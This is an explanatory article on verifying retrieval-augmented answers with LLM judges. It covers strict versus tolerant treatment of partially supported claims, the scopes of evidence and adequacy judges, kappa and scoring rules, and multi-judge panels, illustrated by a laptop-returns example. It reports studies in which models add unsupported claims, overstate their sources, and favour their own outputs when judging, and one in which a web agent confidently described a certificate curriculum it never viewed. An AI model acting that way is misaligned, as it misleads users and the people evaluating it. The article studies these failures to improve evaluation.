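# Checking source-based answers with several LLM judges: strict verification and tolerance of partial support

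## What is checked when a grounded answer is verified?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a large language model answer questions from documents rather than from its training alone. A search engine finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection, such as a company's help pages or a body of case law, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a text-generating model to a searchable store of documents. One attraction was that replacing the store updated the model's knowledge.

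A grounded answer is one that should rest only on its evidence, the passages supplied or retrieved for the question. The basic method does not enforce this restriction. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, a survey by Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026), classes ordinary RAG as "best-effort grounding", meaning that the passages inform the answer but the model can still ignore them or add details of its own. The answer therefore has to be checked.

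People can check whether sources support an answer, but the work is slow. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected almost 11,000 human labels for the RAG track of TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search systems, but their budget covered only the first citation of each sentence. Developers therefore hand much of the work to other language models. In this literature, a judge is a language model paired with a prompt that tells it how to assess another model's output. The prompt matters as well as the model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 models with five prompt designs and reported that the best prompt depended heavily on the model.

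Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant, "Can I return an opened laptop, and on what terms?" The search finds one passage, under which customers may return opened laptops within 14 days, with a 15% fee unless the laptop is faulty. Here are five answers the assistant might give:

- Complete: "Yes, within 14 days. There is a 15% fee unless the laptop is faulty."
- Fee left out: "Yes, you can return it within 14 days."
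- Free postage added: "Yes, within 14 days, with a 15% fee unless the laptop is faulty. Return postage is free."
- Overstated: "Yes, within 14 days. The 15% fee always applies."
- Non-answer: "The policy covers opened laptops."

Each answer contains one or more claims, which are statements that a judge can check on their own. For example, "within 14 days" must be expanded to "customers may return an opened laptop to this shop within 14 days" before it counts as a claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*: nobody can verify "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" was and what time the sentence refers to. According to *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), a claim should also make a single factual assertion and not be a matter of opinion or style.

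### Supported, true and responsive

Rashkin and colleagues propose a test that an ordinary reader can use to check whether the evidence supports a claim. The reader puts "According to the source" in front of the claim and asks whether the resulting sentence is correct. For example, "According to the policy, return postage is free" fails because the passage contains nothing about postage.

The support test does not check whether postage is in fact free, and the shop may well pay for it. If the shop changed its return period last week and the search found the old page, the complete answer passes the test but misinforms the customer. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their test, and they recommend checking the quality of the source separately.

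In practice, many correct answers can lack support from the retrieved documents. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 RAG set-ups and recorded separately whether the search had found every relevant document and whether the final answer was correct. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Google's Gemma 3 model with one of the search methods was right 94% of the time when it answered after a failed search, against 96% after a successful one. A check of factual accuracy alone would have passed most of the answers that followed a failed search, although the model had written them without the documents that should have backed them. FEVER questions have only two possible answers, so guessing helps. On real search-engine queries, the same set-up was right 19% of the time after a failed search and 49% after a successful one.

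Judges should check an answer only against the evidence, but their own world knowledge can affect their verdicts. Illuin Technology's *GroUSE*, a set of 144 tests for judges, includes cases where the testers planted an absurd fact in the source documents and repeated it in the answer. A judge that is checking for support should give that answer high marks. Llama-3 70B, the strongest open-weight judge in the comparison, struggled with this type of test more than with any other.

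"Grounded" means different things in different fields. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, used the word only for answers that rest on the law governing the case, so an answer that faithfully cited a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction counted as "misgrounded". Computer scientists would normally call that answer grounded because it follows the supplied documents.

The remaining property is responsiveness, which is whether the answer addresses what the customer asked. "The policy covers opened laptops" is fully supported but useless. Benchmark designers worry about such answers because a system can keep its support score high by saying very little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons for a fall in revenue and learns only that the company "faced challenges". When unresponsive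 answers were disqualified, systems' scores fell by 1% to 5%, and the first-place model dropped to second.

### Scope, and the three judges

A judge's scope has three parts: what material it receives, what question it must settle, and what unit its verdict covers.

What a judge can catch is limited by the material it is given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a homeowner's question about the average cost of a second-floor extension. The system found three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. Given only that reply, a judge flagged no error in three separate runs, understandably, since the reply looks like commendable caution. Given the passages as well, the judge pointed to one that contained a price range per square foot. On a larger labeled collection, three judges with very different prices had a balanced accuracy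 between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, and chance scores 0.5.

But giving a judge more material does not always help. Jacovi and colleagues tried a judge that decides whether a response addresses the user's request, giving it either the request alone or the request and the source document. All three models they tested did better without the document, on a score that weights both classes of response equally.

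What a judge checks depends on the question it is given, even when the model and the claim stay the same. *JuryProbe* (2026) first gave three judges a claim alone and asked whether it was factually correct, then gave them the claim with a trusted reference and asked whether the two were fully consistent. If the reference were an out-of-date return policy and the claim matched it, a judge could correctly answer "false" to the first question and "true" to the second.

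The organizers of the following year's TREC track checked more than one kind of unit. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, checked whether each sentence was supported by the passage it cited. They also checked completeness, using a list of individual facts ("nuggets") that a good answer should contain. Jacovi and colleagues label the whole response, and fail it if it contains a single unsupported claim.

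Judges fall into three kinds according to their scope. An evidence judge decides whether the evidence supports each claim in the answer. The judge that Thakur and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o is close to this kind. It received one sentence and one cited passage, but not the user's question, and returned "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

An adequacy judge decides whether the answer's meaning addresses the question and covers the points the question requires. For the laptop, there are four: the option to return it, the 14-day limit, the 15% fee and the exemption for faulty machines. The judge must be given this list or the evidence needed to draw it up, because it can't tell from the customer's question that there is a fee.

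An answer-level judge reads the question, the evidence and the whole answer, and returns one verdict. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, also instructs its judge to assess the whole answer, but gives it a reference answer instead of the evidence. The judge must reject a response that contradicts the reference, omits required information, introduces a substantive error or fails to answer the question.

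The right verdict on some of the laptop answers depends on which standard is chosen. An answer has partial support when the evidence backs it only in part, or when the evidence backs it but the answer is incomplete. A strict rule counts such an answer as a failure, while a tolerant rule accepts it or gives it partial credit.

| Answer | Evidence judge | Adequacy judge | Answer-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|
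| Complete | Every claim supported | Answers the question; all points covered | Pass |
| Fee left out | Every claim supported | Answers the question; fee and exemption missing | Fail if strict, pass or partial credit if tolerant |
| Free postage added | Postage claim unsupported, the rest supported | Answers the question; all points covered | Fail if strict, pass or partial credit if tolerant |
| Overstated | Claim about the fee contradicted for faulty laptops, the rest supported | Answers the question; exemption missing | Fail if strict, at most partial credit if tolerant |
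| Non-answer | The only claim is supported | Does not answer the question | Fail |

The evidence judge does not flag the answer that leaves out the fee, and the adequacy judge does not flag the invented postage. Both are correct within their scope. Two answer-level judges could also disagree about either answer without either judge being wrong, if one applies a strict rule and the other a tolerant one.

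### Counting a judge's mistakes

It follows that a judge's errors exist only relative to a standard. A false rejection is the rejection of an answer that meets the chosen standard, and a false acceptance is the acceptance of an answer that fails it. Suppose that people have labeled 100 answers under a tolerant rule, and that a judge then gives its verdict on each. The numbers are invented:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
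|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Fails the standard | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the people on 80 of the 100 answers, so its accuracy is 80%. Accepting every answer would also give 80% accuracy without catching any bad ones, so recall for each class is more informative. The judge accepts 72 of the 80 good answers, a recall of 90%, and rejects 8 of the 20 bad ones, a recall of 40%. Its false rejection rate is therefore 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 60%.

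Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People accept 80% of the answers and the judge accepts 84%. Two independent raters accepting at those rates would both accept 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2% of the time and both reject 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of the time, so they would agree by chance 70.4% of the time. The observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.32. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that accepts everything gets 0.

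Suppose the people now switch to a strict rule, and 10 of the 80 good answers count as bad because they resemble the one that leaves out the fee. The judge had rejected 6 of these and accepted 4. Its verdicts stay the same, but false rejections fall from 8 to 2, false acceptances rise from 12 to 16, and kappa rises to about 0.51.

Real judges are also weak at identifying the smaller class, ungrounded responses, sometimes extremely so. With one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 82% accurate but accepted 95% of the ungrounded responses. When the benchmark's maintainers later chose new judges for *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), they rejected the most accurate candidate, at 81%, because it was poor at identifying ungrounded responses. One of the two judges they chose was 72% accurate.

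Human labels also vary from person to person. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o matched the human label on 56% of the sentences that people had labeled from scratch. The totals for each label imply about 34% agreement by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. An independent person then relabeled a sample of 537 items, and in one comparison this person's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original human judge. When an LLM judge has a low kappa with one person's labels, much of the disagreement may therefore come from how that person labels.

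### Two meanings of "panel"

A panel is two or more judges whose verdicts are combined by a rule. The term covers two rather different designs. In the more common one, several models do the same job. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. *SciEGQA* also uses this design, giving five models identical inputs and an identical instruction and taking the majority verdict.

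Such a panel can dilute the quirks of any one model, including favoritism toward its own outputs. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The panel's other benefits depend on whether its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes when judging whether one text follows from another.

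The other design gives the judges different scopes. Five evidence judges from five companies should all pass "The policy covers opened laptops" because none of them is given the customer's question. A single adequacy judge is given the question, so it could catch the problem even if it runs on the same model as an evidence judge.

A system can also check both whether a response is grounded and whether it addresses the request. Jacovi and colleagues had three models judge each response on both questions. They averaged the models' grounding scores, but disqualified a response as unresponsive only if all three models judged it so.

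## What counts as a partially supported answer?

An answer that invents free postage and an answer that leaves out a fee can both count as partially supported, though they have little else in common. The label covers at least four kinds of case:

- The evidence supports one claim and not another. The answer that adds free postage belongs here.
- A claim is stronger than its evidence. "The 15% fee always applies" turns a rule with an exemption into a rule without one.
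- The evidence supports every claim, but a required point is missing. "Yes, you can return it within 14 days" leaves out the fee.
- The evidence supports a claim only by paraphrase or inference. None of the five laptop answers does this, so here is a sixth: "Yes, you can use it for a week and still send it back." The policy covers opened laptops, and the reader has to infer that a customer who may open a laptop may also use it.

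The complete answer falls outside the list, and so does the non-answer, which is unresponsive.

The boundaries between these cases are blurry. "The fee always applies" may look like an exaggeration of the policy, but a customer with a faulty laptop would call it a contradiction. Nobody would mark down "two weeks" as a paraphrase of "14 days", but "use it for a week" might worry a careful shopkeeper. Whoever designs a judge has to decide how to classify each case, and evaluators have made different choices for 25 years.

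### Strict and lenient marking at TREC

TREC-9, the 2000 edition of the TREC tests, included a question-answering task in which systems returned short answers, each with a document meant to support it. Under the rules in TREC's *QA Judgments*, human assessors read each answer with its document and checked whether the document supported the answer. When an answer was right but its document did not support it (for example, "14 days" with a page about delivery charges), "strict" marking counted the response as wrong and "lenient" marking counted it as correct.

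The assessors labeled each response only once. The organizers applied strict or lenient marking afterwards, when they turned the labels into scores. Lenient marking went further than partial credit, because it dropped the support requirement entirely for correct answers.

The later TREC tracks on retrieval-augmented generation put a middle label between yes and no. For citations, they use the same labels as Thakur and colleagues, "full support", "partial support" and "no support". Completeness has a similar scale, applied to each fact, or nugget, on the checklist. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier nugget evaluations in sorting nuggets into "vital" ones, which an answer must include, and "okay" ones, which are useful but not essential. Its judge then labels each nugget "support", "partially support" or "not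 support". Here "support" describes how fully the answer covers the nugget, not how well a source backs the answer.

The score is a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights

Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "Yes, within 14 days, for a fee." The question's four required points serve as the nuggets. Let the option to return the laptop, the 14-day limit and the 15% fee be vital, with a weight of 1, and the exemption for faulty machines okay, with a weight of 0.5. The reply fully covers the option and the limit, partly covers the fee (it omits the amount) and leaves out the exemption. If full coverage earns 1 and partial coverage earns 0.5, there are four ways to score the same labels:

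| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All nuggets, partial credit | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3.5 | 71% |
| All nuggets, strict | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 3.5 | 57% |
| Vital nuggets only, partial credit | (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 | 83% |
| Vital nuggets only, strict | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 67% |

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing judges, uses an official TREC 2025 ranking based on a "strict vital score". As the name implies, this score ignores "okay" nuggets and gives no credit for partial coverage.

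Strict nugget scoring is more lenient than a strict pass-or-fail rule. The answer "Yes, within 14 days" omits the fee, so a strict pass-or-fail rule would reject it, but it still scores 57% over all nuggets. Partial credit does not change this score because the fee is missing entirely. The answer that adds free postage scores 100% under all four rules because nugget scoring does not check for added information.

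The citation labels do detect additions. If both sentences of the overstated answer cite the policy, "Yes, within 14 days" is fully supported, and an assessor might label "The 15% fee always applies" partially supported. The answer then scores 75% if partial support earns half a point, and 50% under strict scoring.

Ma and colleagues split long answers into paragraphs, label every nugget against every paragraph, and keep the best label for each nugget. If one paragraph mentions a fee and another gives the figure of 15%, each could earn only "partially support". The answer would then get the same label, even though it contains the whole fact.

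### How instructions draw the line

A judge's strictness depends largely on its prompt. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who work for the software company CustomGPT.ai, used a strict prompt that allowed only two verdicts, supported and not supported. A judge had to reject a claim if any materially important part of it was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong about a number or time, too broad in scope, or embellished. A partially supported claim therefore counts as "not supported" unless the judge considers the flaw immaterial, so the verdict can depend heavily on how each judge interprets "materially".

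Small differences in wording can also matter. Before publication, Do Rosario and Atef noticed that one of the two systems they were comparing had instructions to reject claims that named the wrong person or thing, while the other did not. Swapped names account for a large share of the errors in their test data, so the system without this instruction was at a disadvantage. They added the missing instruction and reran the test.

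Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, wrote a more tolerant prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions by citing YouTube videos, and their judges compared each of its claims with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Under the prompt's "Gist" rule, a judge should accept a claim that accurately summarizes the video's topic, action or prediction. Logical consequences also count as supported, so a claim may describe someone walking in the woods as hiking. The prompt does not extend this tolerance to specific details, such as numbers and colors, that appear nowhere in the sources.

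The prompt has no partial label. A judge chooses among seven:

- supported;
- overstated, when the claim exaggerates the certainty or scope of the evidence, for instance by turning "some" into "all";
- understated, when it plays the evidence down;
- contradicted, when it conflicts with the evidence;
- unverifiable, when it adds specific details that the sources lack;
- temporal mismatch, when it places the video's content in a period after the upload;
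- emotion distortion, when it misses sarcasm or tone.

Only the first label counts as support, so an overstated claim fails along with an invented one. The labels still record which fault the judge found.

A third prompt, from Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, sorts the same cases differently. Their project trains models to find several valid answers to ambiguous questions, and it uses other models to verify that search results back each candidate answer. The verifiers may choose "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported". A paraphrase counts as full support, but a claim that needs inference gets the partial label. The verifiers must not grade completeness. Applied to the laptop, the three prompts would give roughly these results:

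| Answer | Do Rosario and Atef | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee left out | Every claim supported | Every claim supported | Supported |
| Free postage added | Postage claim not supported | Postage claim unverifiable | Partially supported |
| Overstated | Fee claim not supported | Fee claim overstated or contradicted | Partially supported |
| "Use it for a week" | Depends on whether use is a material addition | Supported, as a logical consequence | Partially supported |

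All three prompts would pass the answer that omits the fee, even the strict one.

A designer can also omit the intermediate category. Farzi and colleagues test a judge that reads one sentence and one cited document and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the document supports the sentence. The prompt includes eight worked examples. Whether a half-supported sentence gets a "yes" or a "no" depends on those examples and the judge's own tendencies.

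Partial support comes up again when the scores are calculated. Farzi and colleagues compute the share of citations that receive a "yes" and the share of cited sentences whose citations all receive one. If a sentence cites the returns policy, which supports it, and a page about warranties, which does not, it scores 50% on the first measure and zero on the second.

Designers have introduced the partial label for opposite purposes. Zhang and colleagues added it to keep borderline answers from passing as supported, and they count only "supported" as a vote for an answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, added it to avoid discarding borderline evidence. They label each retrieved document by how well it answers the user's question, and they deliberately made "partially supports" broad enough to include documents that are hedged, incomplete or limited to one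 side of the question. They explain that systems limited to "useful" and "useless" refuse to answer whenever no single document is decisive.

Under their grounding score, a claim that rests on a partially supporting document is acceptable as long as the document backs that claim and the response cites it. This makes sense because "partially supporting" describes the document, not the answer. If one page gave the 14-day limit and another gave the fee, each would only partially support an answer to the customer's question, but an answer that combined them could be fully supported.

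### Same instructions, different judges

LLM judges given the same careful definitions can still differ in strictness. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had three models each check 11,943 pairs of claims and videos using an identical prompt. The questions covered medicine, economics and general knowledge. Depending on the subject, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, compared with 3.8% to 6.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 3.7% to 6.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

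Most of the gap comes from the "overstated" label, which made up between 60% and 66% of GPT-5.2's rejections, against 6% to 9% of Gemini's and 11% to 18% of Grok's. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 rejected 18.7% of claims, Gemini 6.0% and Grok 6.5%. Without the claims that each judge called overstated, those rates would be roughly 7%, 6% and 6%. The judges therefore found invented details and contradictions at similar rates and differed mainly over how much exaggeration to allow. The prompt may have contributed, because it does not specify which rule takes priority when a claim captures the gist of a video but drops a caveat.

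The judges gave three different verdicts on one claim. A video about a genetic condition explained that nail changes most often affect the thumbs and become less frequent with each finger, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had written that the changes become less severe. Gemini 3 Flash labeled the claim overstated, GPT-5.2 labeled it unverifiable, and Grok accepted it.

Human checks did not show that any one threshold was correct. GPT-5.2's labels matched one annotator's on 94% of 101 claims and another's on 82% of 102. It rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to its stricter treatment of overstatement. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labeled, but most of the claims each labeled were different, so the gap in match rates may reflect the claims as well as the annotators.

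The verifiers in A2Search also shared a prompt, and they differed most in their use of the middle label. Zhang and colleagues had four models check 208,829 candidate answers, each with the searches behind it. The last column below adds the two favorable labels together:

| Verifier | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Supported or partially supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 20.8% | 6.8% | 72.5% | 27.6% |
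| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.9% | 18.8% | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.7% | 14.9% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.5% | 21.4% | 70.1% | 29.9% |

The four verifiers chose "not supported" at rates within about five percentage points of one another, but their use of "partially supported" ranged from 6.8% to 21.4%. Which verifier looks most lenient therefore depends on whether partial support counts as acceptance. If only full support counts, o4-mini looks the most lenient, accepting more than twice as many answers as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If partial support also counts, o4-mini accepts the fewest.

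Two-way verdicts do not remove such differences. Do Rosario and Atef compared two systems that had the same grounds for rejection, a commercial decision model called Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their average balanced accuracy on 495 human-labeled claims differed by about half a percentage point, but Jev accepted 23% of the claims that people had marked unsupported, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14%.

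Whether a claim counts as partially supported can also depend on the choice of evidence. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 claims that reviewers had made about machine-learning papers. Two models labeled each claim twice, first using the discussion between the authors and the reviewer and then using only the paper, and a person settled disagreements between the models. The number of claims labeled "partially supported" fell from 310 with the discussion to 93 with the paper alone, while "not determined" rose from 84 to 359. One likely reason is that authors often concede part of a criticism in discussion, while the paper may not address it at all.

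Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also had people label 300 of the claims. The automated labels matched the human ones exactly for 90.3% of these claims and were within one step for 97.0%. About two-thirds of the mismatches were therefore between neighboring labels, such as "supported" and "partially supported".

### Answered, or answered and strengthened

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study, examined where people and LLM judges disagree. It gave models three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. One question asked whether a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. In one version, the material said that the surcharge was payable and that family members had the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what the payment covered. The material therefore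 did not support the tempting conclusion that healthcare would be free for everyone.

Scoring each part separately makes it possible to tell apart faults that a single "partially supported" would merge. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose one of six verdicts for each part:

| What the model did | Material covers the part | Material does not cover the part |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from the material only | Correct answer | – |
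| Made an unsupported claim | Answer plus claim | Unsupported claim |
| Made no claim | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |
| Refused on safety or policy grounds | Refusal | Refusal |

Mohammadi also set rules for borderline cases. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning adds no claim, but turning "may" into "will" or "most" into "all" does. An added claim counts even if it is true or hedged. By these rules, the free-postage and overstated laptop answers would both be "answer plus claim", and the answer without the fee would leave out something that the policy covers.

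The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 30 cases, with five responses to each. Without an instruction to answer only from the material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Adding that instruction in one sentence cut the rates to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining failures overstated the material. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "No", and a test score that most programs require became the score needed.

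Mohammadi then checked the judge by labeling three samples of 30 parts without seeing its verdicts. In the first round, before "answer plus claim" was a possible verdict, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of the 30 parts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved an answer with something extra attached. After Mohammadi added that verdict, agreement on a fresh sample fell to 18 parts, with a kappa of 0.45. Five of the 12 disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes, three were added claims that the judge had plainly missed, and four were borderline.

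The rules about paraphrase and strengthening were added after that round. In the third round, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 20 of 30 parts, with a kappa of 0.52. Mohammadi reread the ten disagreements and found three strengthened answers that the judge had missed and three close paraphrases that Mohammadi had wrongly flagged. The judge's reading was better on two more, and the last two were borderline. Both the person and the judge could easily tell "answered" from "not answered", but had trouble telling "answered" from "answered and slightly strengthened". The kappas are rough because the samples were small and the only human labeler had also written the rules, but the same difficulty appeared in every round.

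A different definition of support can also penalize good behavior. Mohammadi ran RAGAS, a standard metric that measures what share of an answer's statements the context supports, on 20 of the hand-labeled responses. All 20 scored below full marks, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. RAGAS counts anything the context does not state as unsupported, including advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information". When the context covers only part of the question, such a metric lowers a model's score for saying that information is missing.

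Finally, Mohammadi replaced the judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and kept the rules and responses the same. For the models with the added instruction, the share of covered parts marked "answer plus claim" rose from 2% to 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 8% to 19% for Llama. For the models without the instruction, the original judge had marked 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's parts and 44% of Llama's as correct. The new judge marked 30% and 32% as correct, too close to say which model did better.

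Strictness therefore depends partly on how the labels are defined. Whoever defines them decides whether an inference, a dropped caveat or a missing fee counts against an answer, and two acceptance rates are comparable only if those decisions match. Each judge must still decide how far a claim may go beyond its evidence, and people disagree with one another about that too.

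## What can an evidence judge and an adequacy judge each detect?

A judge can be strict or tolerant only about the faults it detects, and those depend on what it checks. An evidence judge looks for each of the answer's claims in the evidence, so it detects invented or exaggerated claims. An adequacy judge detects omissions, because it works from a list of required points and looks for each one in the answer.

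### How an evidence judge works

Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "Yes, within 14 days. There is a 15% fee unless it's faulty, and return postage is free." An evidence judge checks this in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. Here there are four: the customer can return the laptop, the limit is 14 days, there is a 15% fee unless the laptop is faulty, and return postage is free.
2. Make each claim readable alone. The third becomes "The shop charges a 15% fee for returning an opened laptop unless the laptop is faulty." If the rewrite dropped the exemption, the judge would check a claim that the assistant never made.
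3. Find the passage that bears on each claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, by whatever standard the prompt sets.
5. Combine the verdicts. The policy supports three of the four claims, so the answer scores 75% on average and fails under a strict rule.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of this kind for web agents, which are models that browse websites to carry out a request. The evidence is whatever appeared on the agent's screen. The judge first turns the screenshots into a written catalog of text and visual details. It then lists the claims in the agent's final answer and attaches any catalog entries that might support each one, leaving the evidence field empty if there are none. Finally, it decides whether the evidence explicitly supports each claim. The answer counts as grounded only if all its core claims pass.

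The prompt separates claims that something exists from claims that give a reason for choosing it. A product's title can show that the product exists, but not that it is easy to use. A claim fails if the judge needs a word such as "likely" or "suggests" to connect the evidence to it.

In one test, a user with a finance background and no technical experience asked for a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on Coursera, the online course site. The agent waited on the home page, clicked nothing, then recommended Google's certificate and confidently described its curriculum. A card on the page showed the certificate's name, which supported the claim that it existed. But nothing on the screen showed that it suited beginners, so the judge found the recommendation unsupported.

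A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. In one furniture recommendation, the product photo showed the round tabletop and slim legs that the agent had described, but the catalog omitted both details, so all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried rejected a supported answer. Judges that used the catalog still agreed with humans more often than judges that worked directly from the screenshots (89% to 97% of the time versus 58% to 72%, depending on how long the agent had browsed).

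### What the judge must see

Kumar and colleagues, who measured the large gain from showing a judge the source, also tested how much of the source it needs. They took answers in which people had marked the errors and showed a judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 91% of the errors, against 93% with the whole source. It made slightly more false accusations, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, which was enough to miss the target they had set in advance. When they removed the nearest sentences and kept the rest, false accusations nearly tripled.

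The third step therefore matters a great deal, and a judge with the wrong passage can seem better than it is. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source for a different question, it found 76% of the errors, up from 61% with no source. But false accusations also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was flagging more text, and some of what it flagged happened to be real errors. With the right source, it found 92% of the errors and made 7.5 false accusations per error-free answer. Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the judge also had the right one. Adding as many as ten lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points.

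Two changes to the instructions reduced false accusations. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false accusations from 3.36 to 2.88 but lowered recall by half a point. Stating what counts as an error removed more false accusations than any other change in that experiment but did not help the judge find more errors. The whole gain in errors found came from giving the judge the source, although Kumar and colleagues made this breakdown only after their original prediction had failed.

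The fourth step does not always need a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also tried a small model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. On answers that stayed close to their source, it found about as many errors as the LLM judge, with a quarter fewer false positives. On news summaries, which paraphrase heavily, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance.

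Acting on verdicts from a judge that lacks the necessary material can make responses worse. In another experiment, models followed instructions with requirements that a program could check, then revised their responses using a judge's feedback. The initial responses met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had seen only the responses, the figure fell to 70%. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, it rose from 84% to 87%.

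### Supported answers and sufficient evidence

Whether the evidence supports an answer and whether it is enough to answer the question are separate issues. Suppose a customer asks whether an item can be returned and on what terms, but the search finds only the first half of the returns policy, which gives the 14-day limit. The answer "Yes, within 14 days" is fully supported, but the evidence is insufficient to answer the question about terms. If the search finds the whole policy, the evidence is sufficient, but the assistant can still make up a claim that postage is free.

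Von Däniken and colleagues used a separate judge for each of their two checks, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The retrieval judge receives the question and the documents, never the answer, and decides whether the documents are "sufficient for answering the question". The task judge also receives the answer and decides whether it is "relevant". The prompt tells it to consider whether the answer addresses every aspect of the question and gives only correct information from the documents. Its single yes or no therefore covers both adequacy and support. On the laptop question, the two judges should return these verdicts:

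| Documents and answer | Retrieval judge: enough evidence? | Task judge: good answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy, complete answer | Yes | Yes |
| Full policy, free postage added | Yes | No |
| Full policy, fee left out | Yes | No |
| Full policy, "I don't know" | Yes | No |
| Page about delivery charges, "I don't know" | No | No |

The task judge gives the same verdict on an invented claim, an omission and a refusal. The retrieval judge's verdict is also needed to tell an unnecessary refusal from a justified one.

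That distinction can reveal differences between systems with similar accuracy. Von Däniken and colleagues counted a model as behaving well if it answered correctly when the search had found everything relevant, or declined to answer when it had not. On real search-engine queries with one of the search methods, Apertus, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 each answered correctly about 24% of the time. But Apertus behaved well on only 16% of the queries, compared with 41% for Gemma and 50% for Qwen, mainly because Apertus hardly ever declined.

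Those figures come from the datasets' own labels, and the LLM judges reproduced such labels imperfectly. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia articles, the retrieval judge passed 77% of sufficient document sets and 17% to 19% of insufficient ones. The task judge accepted 88% to 94% of correct answers and 32% to 43% of incorrect ones.

The labels probably make both judges look worse than they were. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference character for character, so a judge was marked wrong for accepting a right answer in different words. Documents counted as sufficient only if both articles were present, but one was sometimes enough. With one search method, Qwen was correct on 68% of the questions it answered when it had both articles, 49% when it had one and 24% when it had neither.

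Nam and colleagues also separated the two questions. People wrote down what an agent would have to see on the website to justify an answer, and the judge checked whether the agent had seen it. On the English tasks, an agent running on Google's Gemini produced a useful-looking answer 87% of the time. In 70% of the tasks it had also seen the required evidence, and in 56% the evidence supported all its core claims as well. So in 17% of the tasks the agent gave a useful-looking answer without having seen the required evidence, and in another 14% it had seen the evidence but made at least one core claim that the evidence didn't support.

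### How an adequacy judge works

An adequacy judge lists the points that a good answer needs, checks whether the answer expresses each one in any wording, and reports what is missing. An evasive answer covers few or none of these points, even if it is well supported.

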